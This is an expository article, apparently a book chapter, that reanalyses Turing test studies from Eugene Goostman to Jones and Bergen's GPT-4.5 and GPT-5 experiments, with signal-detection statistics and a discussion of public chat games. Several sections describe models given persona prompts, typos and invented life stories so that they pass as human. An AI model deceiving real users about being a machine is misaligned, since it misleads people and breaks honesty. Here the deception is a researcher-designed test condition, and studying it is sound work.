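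Another problem with the 33% is that it isn't a win rate. Interrogators could mark each witness separately as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah counted "unsure" as a success for the program. Their comments on the individual chats are enough to reconstruct all 30 verdicts. The last column gives the likely result if the interrogators had been forced to pick one witness as the human, as in Turing's game.

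| Verdict on Eugene | Verdict on the human | Interrogators | Likely forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Human | 17 | Right |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 | Right |
| Unsure | Human | 2 | Right |
| Machine | Machine | 2 | Unclear |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 | Unclear |
| Human | Human | 4 | Unclear |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 | Wrong |
| Human | Machine | 2 | Wrong |

Only two of the 30 interrogators mistook Eugene Goostman for the human and the human for the machine. If the seven unclear cases had split evenly, Eugene's win rate would have been about 22%. Reports that it convinced ten people it was human, such as Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, overstate the result, because only six interrogators said it was human.

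Warwick and Shah call their count strict because they left out three interrogators who recognised Eugene but failed to recognise the human. Including them would have raised the score to 43%. But they were lenient in counting the four unsure verdicts in Eugene's favour. If one of those four interrogators had written "machine", Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and missed the target of more than 30%.

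Other critics looked at what the program typed. *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, traced every reply in a sample conversation to the methods of ELIZA, a program then almost fifty years old. This suggests that five minutes split between two witnesses was not a demanding test, but it doesn't settle whether Eugene passed, because how a machine produces its answers doesn't matter under Turing's rules.

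### People taken for machines

Five of Eugene's 30 interrogators called the human witness a machine, nearly as many as called Eugene human. Shah and a co-author had named this mistake the "confederate effect" in 2005, because psychologists call a person who is in on an experiment a confederate. It had already happened at the first Loebner contest in 1991, where three of the ten interrogators took Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, for a computer. One reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Epstein adds that she quoted long passages word for word and that her replies appeared on the screen all at once, while Weintraub's program imitated a person typing and making corrections. At the third contest, interrogators mistook two of the five human witnesses for programs, and one rated the winning program above both of them, according to Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994).

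Joking, like knowing too much, can lead an interrogator to mistake a human for a machine. In a test at the Royal Society, an interrogator asked a woman how many left hands she had, and she replied that she had the same number as right hands. The interrogator called her a machine and gave her 20 out of 100 for humanlike conversation. Warwick and Shah had noticed in earlier tests that people tend to associate jokes with programs. By 1971, Colby and colleagues had found in informal trials that ordinary interrogators couldn't tell a human who joked around from a program with a poor grasp of English.

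Other witnesses were dull. They gave short, accurate answers and waited for the next question, while Eugene talked about his guinea pig. They also typed more slowly than Eugene. One man took 55 seconds to send his first reply, sent only two in the whole chat, and lost to Eugene. He had no reward for seeming human and no instructions to try, although in Turing's test the human witness is supposed to help the interrogator.

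Mistaking a human for a machine can also improve a program's score. Shieber noticed this about the 1991 contest, where the interrogators knew that at least two witnesses were human, and exactly two were. Anyone who classed Clay as a machine therefore had to class at least one program as human. The same is true of every two-witness test with a forced choice, so a program can win more games because its human opponents are bored, give short answers or joke too much.

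## What changes when the interrogator talks to only one witness?

In a one-witness test, a machine can't benefit from being paired with a dull human. Several of the first tests of large language models used this format, as do the large public games on the web. Removing the second witness changes both the interrogator's task and the meaning of a machine's score.

### Nobody to compare with

An interrogator with two witnesses can ask both the same question and compare the answers. With one witness, the interrogator can only compare the answers with their own idea of how people and machines write, which may be peculiar. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, report on 616 one-witness games among 111 undergraduates. In one conversation from the paper, the interrogator was 100% confident that a human witness was an AI, partly because the witness chose chips and guacamole for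 Friendsgiving, a Thanksgiving dinner among friends.

The interrogator also doesn't know how many of the witnesses are machines. Turing worried that cautious jurors would always answer "machine", and a trusting person can make the opposite mistake.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, give both differences as reasons to expect two-witness tests to be harder for machines. They also think that a machine that does well as the only witness might be easily mistaken for a human, while one that interrogators pick over a real human half the time is indistinguishable from a human. This is right if "indistinguishable" means indistinguishable to those interrogators in the time they had.

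### Why researchers use one witness anyway

Researchers use one witness mainly because it is convenient. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen ran one-witness games on a public website, where visitors waited for a partner. If no other person joined within about 45 seconds, the site supplied a language model. It also made people wait for a model about as long as recent players had waited for a human, so that the delay wouldn't reveal which they had been given. A two-witness test would have needed two people online at the same time for every game.

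The one-witness format loses some of its advantage in needing fewer people if the researcher also wants a human baseline, which is how often interrogators judge real humans to be human in the same test. Suppose the researcher wants 100 games per machine and 100 baseline games, and nobody plays twice. Testing one machine with one witness takes 100 interrogators, plus 200 people for the baseline games, while 100 two-witness games take 200 people. Each extra machine adds 100 people in the one-witness format and 200 in the two-witness format, so the one-witness format needs fewer people only with three or more machines.

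A better argument for using one witness is that the machine's score no longer depends on which human it is paired with. Eugene Goostman beat a man who sent two replies in five minutes, and it is hard to know how much credit the program deserves. The machine is still compared with human witnesses through the baseline, but the baseline is an average over many games.

A one-witness test is also closer to ordinary life. Someone who gets a message from a stranger usually has no second stranger to compare them with, so this format may be a better guide to whether people will notice when they are talking to a machine online.

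### Sensitivity and response bias

A one-witness verdict reflects both the interrogator's *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell humans from machines, and their *response bias*, which is their tendency to answer "human" or "machine" regardless of the evidence. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which they first used to study how people detect faint sounds and lights. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

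The theory assumes that each witness seems more or less human to the interrogator, and that this impression can be pictured as a number. The numbers vary among humans and among machines, forming a bell curve for each group. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the interrogator can't tell the groups apart. If it is 1, the average human seems one standard deviation more human than the average machine, but the curves still overlap a lot.

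With one witness, the interrogator needs a cutoff and answers "human" when their impression of the witness is above it. An unbiased interrogator puts the cutoff halfway between the average impressions for humans and machines. The bias measure, c, is the cutoff's signed distance from that halfway point, and it is negative for an interrogator who leans towards "human". The table shows three interrogators who all have a d′ of 1.

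| Interrogator | Humans judged human | Machines judged human | Accuracy with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "human" (c = −1) | 93% | 69% | 62% |
| Unbiased (c = 0) | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| Leans towards "machine" (c = +1) | 31% | 7% | 62% |

The three interrogators are equally good at telling humans from machines, yet the same machine could score anywhere from 7% to 69% depending on which of them questioned it. Its score means little without knowing how the same interrogators judged humans.

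The estimate of d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of humans judged human, F is the share of machines judged human, and z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

### What the second witness is worth

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. An unbiased interrogator with one witness sets the cutoff halfway between the two averages, d′/2 from each, and so answers correctly with probability Φ(d′/2). When d′ is 1, this probability is Φ(0.5), or about 69%.

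With two witnesses, the interrogator needs no cutoff and picks whichever one seems more human. The choice is right if the human made the stronger impression. The gap between the two impressions averages d′, but because both vary, it has a standard deviation of √2. The probability of being right is therefore Φ(d′/√2), or about 76% when d′ is 1.

Adding a second witness therefore raises an unbiased interrogator's accuracy by about 7 percentage points. The two biased interrogators in the table would gain more, going from 62% to 76%, because they can't favour "human" or "machine" when they have to choose between two witnesses.

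These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The impressions follow normal curves with equal spread.
- The impression one witness makes doesn't affect the other's.
- The interrogator has no preference for the left or right side of the screen.
- Each of the two witnesses gets as much attention as a single witness would.

The assumption about attention is the doubtful one, because most two-witness tests divide a fixed time between two conversations. Suppose each message adds an equal and independent piece of evidence. Then d′ grows with the square root of the number of messages, so halving the messages cuts a d′ of 1 to 0.71. Accuracy with two witnesses falls to Φ(0.71/√2), or 69%, the same as the unbiased interrogator's accuracy with one. Under a tight time limit, adding a second witness may do little more than remove the interrogator's bias.

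Shah, Warwick and colleagues (2014), in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, compared the one-witness and two-witness formats at Bletchley Park in June 2012. Thirty interrogators met five programs, and every round lasted five minutes in both formats. Interrogators failed to recognise the machine in 7 of 30 one-witness games (23%) and in 8 of 60 games that paired a machine with a human (13%). Shah and colleagues conclude that the two-witness test was almost twice as hard for machines.

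The evidence is weaker than that, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in four (p = 0.23). Two of the seven one-witness errors were also verdicts of "unsure". If only verdicts of "human" count as errors, the rates were 17% with one witness and 13% with two. Interrogators in the two-witness games also couldn't assume that every pair contained one machine, because some pairs were two humans or two machines. They called both witnesses human in four of their eight errors.

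One of these games shows how divided attention can help a machine. The interrogator sent seven messages to the program and three to the human. The program wrote that it had no true sense of colour and could see only "RGB values", then followed with a joke it described as popular in robotic circles. The human said his parents had named him Buzz after a lawnmower. The interrogator judged both to be human. Shah and colleagues wondered whether two-witness games should last twice as long, or allow a fixed number of questions.

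### GPT-4 at 54 per cent

Jones and Bergen (2024) reported the best-known one-witness test of a language model, now mainly of historical interest, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and assigned 100 of them to be human witnesses. Each of the others played one game of up to five minutes, questioning a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model) or ELIZA.

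GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both used the persona that had done best on the public website, a blunt young person who typed in lower case and was bad at maths. The prompt also listed recent news so that the models wouldn't seem ignorant of events after their training. The software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing.

| Witness | Judged human | d′ against the human witnesses | Win rate this predicts with two witnesses |
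|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 0.34 | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 0.44 | 38% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 1.21 | 20% |

Jones and Bergen set two conditions for a pass in advance. Interrogators had to judge ELIZA human significantly less than half the time, to show that they were paying attention, and the rate at which they judged GPT-4 human could not be significantly below 50%. GPT-4 passed, and Jones and Bergen call the result the first robust demonstration of a machine passing a one-witness test.

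But 54% doesn't make GPT-4 indistinguishable from a human. In a two-witness test, 50% is chance level, but in a one-witness test it means only that interrogators judged the machine to be human half the time. To be indistinguishable, the machine must match the rate for real humans, which here was 67%. If interrogators had judged 95% of humans to be human, GPT-4's 54% would have meant a d′ of about 1.5, and they could have told the two apart fairly well. If they had judged only 54% of humans to be human, d′ would have been 0.

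The actual rates of "human" verdicts, 67% for humans and 54% for GPT-4, give a d′ of z(67%) − z(54%), or 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34. Across these two kinds of witness, interrogators leaned towards answering "human" (c = −0.27), which lifted GPT-4's score above 50% even though it seemed somewhat less human than the humans did. If interrogators had the same sensitivity with two witnesses, GPT-4 should win about 40% of its games.

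That prediction treats some 400 people as one interrogator. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and bias, and nobody can check whether the interrogators were similar when each person plays once. If they had different cutoffs, the pooled d′ is too low, and GPT-4 would do even worse with two witnesses than predicted. The method works reasonably well for ELIZA. Its predicted win rate is 20%, and it won 23% of the two-witness games that Jones and Bergen later ran with other participants.

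The sample is too small to settle whether people could tell GPT-4 from a human at all. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators judged humans to be human significantly more often than they did GPT-4 (z = 2.42), but this figure seems to come from a different comparison. The percentages and group sizes imply that 68 of 101 verdicts on humans were "human", against 54 of 100 on GPT-4, which gives z = 1.93 and p = 0.054. Comparing humans with GPT-3.5 gives exactly 2.42. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's d′ runs from about 0 to 0.7, so the title's claim that people "cannot distinguish" the two is stronger than the data support, though the data don't quite refute it.

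Three quarters of the witnesses in the experiment were machines, but interrogators were told only that the match would be random, so they didn't know how common machines were. They answered "human" in just under half of the games, much as one would expect if they assumed an even split. They were right about 60% of the time, while always answering "machine" would have been right 75% of the time.

Interrogators' expectations also change over the years. Jones and Bergen suggest that humans scored as low as 67% because people now have a higher opinion of AI, and so suspect more of the humans they meet of being machines. If so, a machine's one-witness score can fall even if the machine stays the same, and scores from different years are hard to compare without a human baseline for each. In the later student games, Rathi and colleagues found that interrogators judged 71% of humans and 40% of machines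 to be human, a d′ of about 0.8, although the machines included ELIZA and versions of GPT-4o with weak prompts.

### One small model in both formats

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) tested Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model from Meta, in both formats. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. In half of the games, the model had a persona prompt that called for typos, hesitation, sarcasm and personal anecdotes.

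| Prompt | Accuracy with one witness | Accuracy with two witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points without the persona and 27 with it. The printed chi-squared values, which measure how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the format made no difference, are 4.97 without the persona and 6.21 with it, but they don't match the counts. Recalculating them from the table gives 6.21 without the persona (p = 0.013) and 5.24 with it (p = 0.022), so the printed 6.21 appears to be in the wrong row. Both differences are still significant at the usual 5% level, with samples of about 30 to 40 games.

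It is much less clear that the second witness caused these results, because Rahimov and colleagues changed other things too. The one-witness games lasted two minutes and paid a flat 50 cents. The two-witness games lasted five minutes and doubled the pay of both the interrogator and the human witness if the interrogator was right. Only the two-witness games used a quiz on the instructions to screen out inattentive people. The extra time matters less than it seems, because splitting five minutes between two conversations leaves two and a half for each. The bonus could matter more, because it gave the human witness a reason to try to convince the interrogator.

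The one-witness games also had no human witnesses. People were told that their partner might be human, but it was always the model. "Accuracy" in these games is therefore the share of people who answered "machine", and anyone who always gave that answer would have scored 100%. Without human witnesses for comparison, the results can't show whether people could tell the model from a human or were just inclined toward one answer.

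Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much the second witness could have contributed. The two-witness accuracies correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1 without the persona and 0.8 with it. An unbiased interrogator with the same sensitivity but only one witness would have been right about 85% and 65% of the time, respectively. The second witness would account for 6 to 8 of the 25 or so percentage points. The rest must come from a tendency to answer "human" in the one-witness games, from the differences in pay, time and screening, or from chance.

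Rahimov and colleagues object to Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment partly because interrogators identified GPT-4 correctly in only 46% of its games. They argue that accuracy below 50% means the test was run incorrectly, because a machine should never seem more human than humans do. Their own one-witness test also fails by that rule, with 44% accuracy. But the rule doesn't suit a one-witness test. Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans 67% of the time, so GPT-4 did not seem more human than they did. A tendency to answer "human" is enough to push accuracy on a machine below 50%.

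## What happens when the public plays online?

A public website can run thousands of Turing tests a day because its visitors volunteer as both interrogators and human witnesses. But the researcher gives up most control over who plays and how seriously they take it.

### How an online test works

The site that Jones and Bergen built for *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, turingtest.live, originally used one witness. A game went like this:

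1. A visitor read the rules, agreed to take part in research and entered a waiting room, where the software found another visitor or supplied a language model.
2. If it found another visitor, it chose at random which of them would be the interrogator. Anyone who got a model was always the interrogator.
3. The interrogator wrote first, and the two then took turns, sending one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The software blocked pasting and filtered out abuse.
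4. The software held back the model's replies so that its speed wouldn't give it away.
5. After five minutes at most, the interrogator answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and could add a reason.

The delay before a machine's reply was one second, plus 0.3 seconds per character (a typing speed of about 40 words a minute), plus a random pause to imitate thinking. A 30-character reply took at least ten seconds and a 300-character one more than a minute and a half, so a talkative persona used up much of the interrogator's time. The site also showed a "typing" animation two to five seconds after each message, whether a human or a machine was answering. The delays seem to have worked, because interrogators mentioned slow replies as a sign of a human about equally often for humans and machines.

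### Two minutes with a stranger

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, launched the largest public game, "Human or Not?", in April 2023 and eventually counted more than 15 million conversations. Over 1.5 million people played in the first month, which Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human or Not?*.

Each chat lasted two minutes. Players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message of up to 100 characters, so each side usually sent four or five. Both players asked and answered questions, and each guessed at the end whether the other was a human or a machine. Because neither was the fixed interrogator, people spent some of the chat trying to show that they were human.

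The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and the company's own Jurassic-2, and played different characters. These included a sassy production worker from Rio de Janeiro, a vet in Honolulu who rudely told people to look facts up on Google, and Moses, who urged people to follow him to the promised land and insisted that he had never had horns. Some prompts included local weather and headlines, and some bots left the chat if a player was offensive.

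Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time about humans and 60% of the time about bots, which Jannai and colleagues call "not much higher than chance". But bots and humans weren't equally common, so chance isn't 50% here. The three percentages imply that about 38% of guesses were about bots (31% to 46%, allowing for rounding), so someone who always answered "human" would have been right about 62% of the time, close to the players' 68%. The players' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.87, which would give an accuracy of roughly 73% with two witnesses.

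### Which tactics worked?

Jannai and colleagues sorted conversations by what the player did. The d′ column is calculated from their percentages.

| What the player did | Right about humans | Right about bots | d′ | Human partners who judged the player human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 60% | 0.87 | 73% |
| Was very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 0.93 | 69.2% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 1.06 | 86.7% |
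| Asked for things AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 1.05 | 85.1% |
| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 0.97 | – |
| Used phrases typical of AI | 80.5% | 54.6% | 0.98 | 75.3% |

Polite players were more trusting, so they were right more often about humans and wrong more often about bots. Their ability to tell the two apart was no worse than average. Rude players did better with both humans and bots. Rudeness may not have caused this, since players chose their own tactics and the better players may have been ruder to begin with. Rudeness did make both people and bots seem human, and players recognised vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time.

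Looking for typos was a poor tactic, because many bots had instructions to make them. When players commented on spelling, they recognised bots in only 54.7% of chats. Questions about relationships, opinions and religion made almost no difference, since the bots could draw on invented life stories. Some players switched languages and caught bots that understood every word while claiming to know only English. Others asked for words spelled backwards, which was hard for models because they process text in chunks larger than a letter.

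### People pretending to be bots

Many players pretended to be machines for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases that humans typed. Human partners still judged 75% of the people who used such phrases to be human, slightly above the average for everyone, while players judged only 32% of the bots that used them to be human. AI21 Labs suggests that people who kept playing learned to associate robotic language with a human playing a bot. The players most often mistaken for bots instead reused replies that bots had sent them in earlier games.

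People who convincingly pretend to be bots reduce how often humans are judged human, but they can also increase how often bots are. When a bot's message made no sense, players often assumed that a human was imitating a bot. Other players' pretence therefore excused the bots' strange answers, whereas PARRY's programmers had to invent a paranoid patient to excuse its answers. The company had foreseen some of this and never told players how their partners had voted, so that nobody could count successful deceptions.

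### turingtest.live in 2023

Jones and Bergen gave players fixed roles and told witnesses to convince the interrogator that they were human, but some witnesses pretended to be AI. 1,979 people completed 6,845 games, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* analyses 4,730 of them. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 games because the interrogator had met a machine in each of the previous three. These runs often happened when nobody else was online, and they led interrogators to expect another machine. Jones and Bergen dropped 11 more games because the interrogator knew the witness personally.

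The machines were ELIZA and 45 combinations of a model, a prompt and a setting for how random the replies should be.

| Witness | Games | Judged human | Judged human in interrogators' first games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 793 | 66% | 63% of 308 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 855 | 49.7% | 51% of 709 |
| GPT-4, second-best prompt | 90 | 39% | 38% of 37 |
| GPT-4, worst prompt | 18 | 6% | 11% of 9 |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 79 | 20% | 26% of 19 |
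| ELIZA | 171 | 22% | 15% of 39 |

The same model scored anywhere from 6% to 49.7% depending on its instructions. The 6% is one success in only 18 games, since the software gave more games to witnesses that were doing well. Even small changes could lower the best prompt's score, which fell to 30% with a less random setting and to 35% when the prompt asked for fewer spelling mistakes, though these figures come from only 80 and 57 games. ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 partly because some interrogators thought it was too bad to be a current AI.

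The first version of *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, from October 2023, reported a top score of 41% for GPT-4. The later result was 49.7%, so the score also depended on when Jones and Bergen stopped looking for better prompts. They considered even the later result ambiguous because it was close to half but well below the rate for humans.

Another problem is that the overall scores for the best prompt and for the humans come from judges with different amounts of practice. As the last column shows, newcomers judged 83% of the prompt's games but only 39% of the humans' games. In first games alone, the gap narrows from 16 points to 12, which is still too large to be explained by chance.

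### Volunteers, paid workers and students

The players in public online tests are people who chose to take part. Jones and Bergen found theirs through social media, and AI21's players were English-speaking internet users who liked this sort of game. Keen players also contribute many games each. Amos Meron of AI21 told The Jerusalem Post a day after the launch that people were coming back for five or ten games. On turingtest.live, 88% of people played fewer than four games, yet the average was about three and a half, so a small group must have played many games.

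Interrogators on turingtest.live became more accurate as they played more games, whether the witness was a human or a machine. So they weren't just learning to answer "machine" more often, which would have made them worse at recognising humans.

The volunteers don't seem to have been especially careless, since paid workers, who might be expected to be more attentive, produced very similar results. For their 2024 one-witness test, Jones and Bergen offered Prolific workers $2.50 for a ten-minute task and excluded 32 people who had already used the website. ELIZA's score was the same as with the volunteers, and the score for humans was one point higher.

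In their 2026 two-witness test, Jones and Bergen ran the same games with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from Prolific. The students correctly picked the human in 61% of their games, while the workers did so in 47%. All six machines did better against the workers. The language model Llama 3.1 with a persona won 65% of its games against the workers but only 45% against the students. An experimenter who tested only the students would have reached a different conclusion about that model from one who tested only the workers.

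The students asked more logic and maths questions, while the workers asked more about emotions and tried to get witnesses to say taboo things. These choices explain little of the difference in accuracy, because the students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies. Each group also supplied its own human witnesses, so the students may have been better interrogators or just easier to recognise as human.

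A newer risk of paying people to take part online is that the human witness may be using a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) surveyed about 50 people on Prolific and about 50 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and flagged 8% and 84% of them, respectively, as using language models. This problem may also have affected Rahimov and colleagues' games on Mechanical Turk, but their interrogators could hardly have been so accurate against the model without a persona if most of the human witnesses had been passing on a chatbot's replies.

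Witnesses who are blocked from pasting an answer can still retype it. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), a study of an economic game on Prolific, used a comprehension test to keep out bots but notes that people who consult a chatbot on a second device are much harder to catch. Supervision makes this cheating harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) assigned a researcher to each participant in one part of their study, but that part had only 30 people.

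### What do a million games measure?

A score from 100 games has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. AI21 based its percentages on the first two million conversations, so the margin for the 60% is roughly a tenth of a point. Repeat players widen it somewhat, but it is still tiny.

The margin of error covers only chance differences in which games were sampled, not the effect of the rules, which is the same in every game. If a bot fools 40% of people in two minutes and would fool 20% in five, a million two-minute games will give almost exactly 40% and no information about the longer test. AI21's game was easy for a machine because each side sent only four or five short messages, so a player who got an odd answer had little chance to follow it up.

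Jones and Bergen tried one of AI21's published prompts with GPT-4 on turingtest.live, and interrogators judged it human in 21% of 43 games. Even with so few games, the 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% falls below the 40% that AI21's bots averaged. The longer chats may explain the difference, but it may also arise because AI21's figure covers many different bots and because interrogators on turingtest.live tended to answer "machine".

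### Public games in 2025 and 2026

AI21's game has closed, though it came back for a while in 2024, as PC Gamer reported. turingtest.live is still running, but under UC San Diego's instructions each game now has two witnesses and lasts five minutes, so it needs two people online. Other public games use groups, such as *The Turing Game*, or speech. The speech game in *Human or Machine?* (2026) had collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 players by September 2025.

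Two people known as Oleg and Kate created the busiest successor, an unrelated site also called Human or Not. It keeps the two-minute chats but adds points and global leaderboards, which AI21 had avoided to discourage people from gaming the system. Its bots use models from Google and OpenAI. In late 2026, Human or Not's *The Turner Index* reported that players had mistaken AI for a human in 35% of games over the previous week, based on 157,043 conversations.

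The figure has fallen from 40% in 2023, but this does not show that bots have become less convincing, because players may have become more suspicious. Also, 62% of the games are now against AI, so players who have noticed this have good reason to answer "AI". The index also gives no rate for human partners. The 35% was four points higher than the week before. With this many games, chance is very unlikely to explain the rise, so the players, the bots or both must have changed within a week.

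## Have language models passed the test with two witnesses?

At least three language models have passed a two-witness test, after earlier attempts went badly. All three had a persona prompt, which told them what sort of person to be, and two of them did much worse without it.

### Ten games on WhatsApp

Restrepo Echavarría published a two-witness test of ChatGPT-4 in 2025. In each of ten games, an interrogator used WhatsApp to chat with the machine and a human, one after the other. A session lasted about seven minutes, though it isn't clear whether a session was one chat or both. According to Rahimov and colleagues, interrogators identified the machine in nine of the ten games. When Restrepo Echavarría asked how they could tell, they said, in effect, that the machine's replies were more intelligent than the human's.

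Someone guessing would get at least nine of ten games right about 1.1% of the time. (The published figure of just under 1% is the chance of getting exactly nine.) These interrogators could almost certainly do better than guess, but ten games give only a rough idea of how much better. The 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT-4's win rate runs from below 1% to about 45%, so it might or might not have reached the 30% in Turing's forecast over a longer series. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) challenges the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails, partly because the sample is small.

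Temtsin and colleagues' interrogators at Canterbury correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games, which supports the same conclusion. But each experiment tested one model with one prompt, and GPT-4's score on Jones and Bergen's public website had varied greatly with the prompt.

### 1,023 games on a split screen

Jones and Bergen ran a much larger test, with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 paid workers from Prolific. They released the results in 2025 and published a fuller version, which added a longer test, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The students, who averaged 21 years old and played for course credit, went first. The workers, who averaged 39, then played almost identical games to check the first result. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before each study.

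Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, in random order. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, knew that one witness was human and the other a machine, and sent the first message in each. Players took turns sending messages of up to 300 characters, and the witnesses couldn't read each other's replies. After five minutes, or sooner if they liked, interrogators picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They didn't find out whether they were right. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages in each conversation, about four of them from the interrogator.

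Jones and Bergen mainly tested GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta, each with and without a persona. They added two weaker systems: GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that played without a persona, and ELIZA, again included to check that interrogators were paying attention. Every interrogator was due to meet GPT-4.5 with a persona, Llama with a persona, either GPT-4.5 or Llama without one, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA, so each model with a persona played about twice as many games as each of the other systems.

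| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific workers | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
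| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 21% |

The overall rates are the published ones. The counts give 35% for GPT-4.5 without a persona and 22% for GPT-4o, each one percentage point different from the published rate.

A machine passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, provided that ELIZA's was. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups. GPT-4.5 with a persona passed, winning significantly more than half its games in each group.

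The evidence that Llama passed is weaker. Llama won significantly more than half its games against the workers but only 45% against the students. That 45% isn't significantly below 50% (the article reports p = 0.08, though its z value of −0.96 implies 0.17). With 108 games, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Llama may have been as convincing as a real student, or the students may have had a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect.

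### More human than the humans

Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators can only compare each witness with their own ideas of how humans and AI behave. A machine can seem more human than a real person by fitting the interrogator's idea of a human better and by avoiding the habits people expect of chatbots. Even two human witnesses wouldn't necessarily be chosen equally often, since some people come across as more human than others in a short typed chat.

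A machine that wins 73% of its games is not strictly indistinguishable from a human, because an interrogator who always named the witness that seemed *less* human as the human would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. But it is hard to say that the machine failed Turing's game, since Turing asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly, and these interrogators were wrong nearly three times in four.

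Rahimov and colleagues proposed a rule that no machine should ever do better than 50%. This makes more sense with two witnesses than with one, because two equally convincing witnesses would each get 50%. But the rule assumes that a human witness is always as convincing as a human can be. The Loebner contests had already shown otherwise, when interrogators took a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

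Jones and Bergen ran no man-woman games, so we can't tell how GPT-4.5 would have done by Copeland's standard with these interrogators. Its 73% is well above the 57% that the men at Canterbury scored when imitating women, but those men faced different interrogators, who had no time limit.

### Fifteen minutes

An obvious criticism of the first two studies is that five minutes is short, especially when the interrogator has to split it between two conversations. Jones and Bergen therefore repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and 205 people from Prolific. Nobody could finish early, so all 396 games ran the full 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, almost three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona.

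| Machine | Wins in 15-minute games | Win rate | Same machine in 5-minute games on Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 | 59% | – |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 84 of 151 | 56% | 65% |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 17% | 27% |

Both language models passed again, even though interrogators had three times as long to pick out the human. GPT-5's win rate was only just significantly above 50% after Jones and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.05), and Llama's was not significantly different from 50%.

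The five-minute limit may still have helped the machines a little. Llama and ELIZA played in both versions, and both did about ten points worse in the long games. Neither drop is significant alone, but a fall this large across the two would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.03). Other differences between the versions could also explain the drop. People in the long version were interrogators twice instead of four times, and they came from the same website at a later date, when they may have known more about chatbots. GPT-5's lower score doesn't show whether the time limit mattered, because GPT-5 is a different model from GPT-4.5 and nobody ran it in the five-minute games.

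The evidence about time from the five-minute games is also mixed. Interrogators who took longer were more accurate against Llama and less accurate against ELIZA, with no clear effect overall. But these interrogators, like those at Canterbury, chose when to stop, so the extra time may not have caused the differences in accuracy.

Fifteen minutes is still short compared with the time a con artist might spend on a victim, so Jones and Bergen suggest games of one or several hours. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for research on AI copies of particular people, stresses that these results show only that models seem generically human to strangers during a few minutes of text conversation.

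### A 19-year-old who isn't trying very hard

Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Their instructions also included the rules that the human players had read, a description of the chat window, and news from after the model's training. They even added facts that the players would have in common, such as what the Prolific task paid or which psychology courses were running that term. A model without a persona was therefore still quite well prepared.

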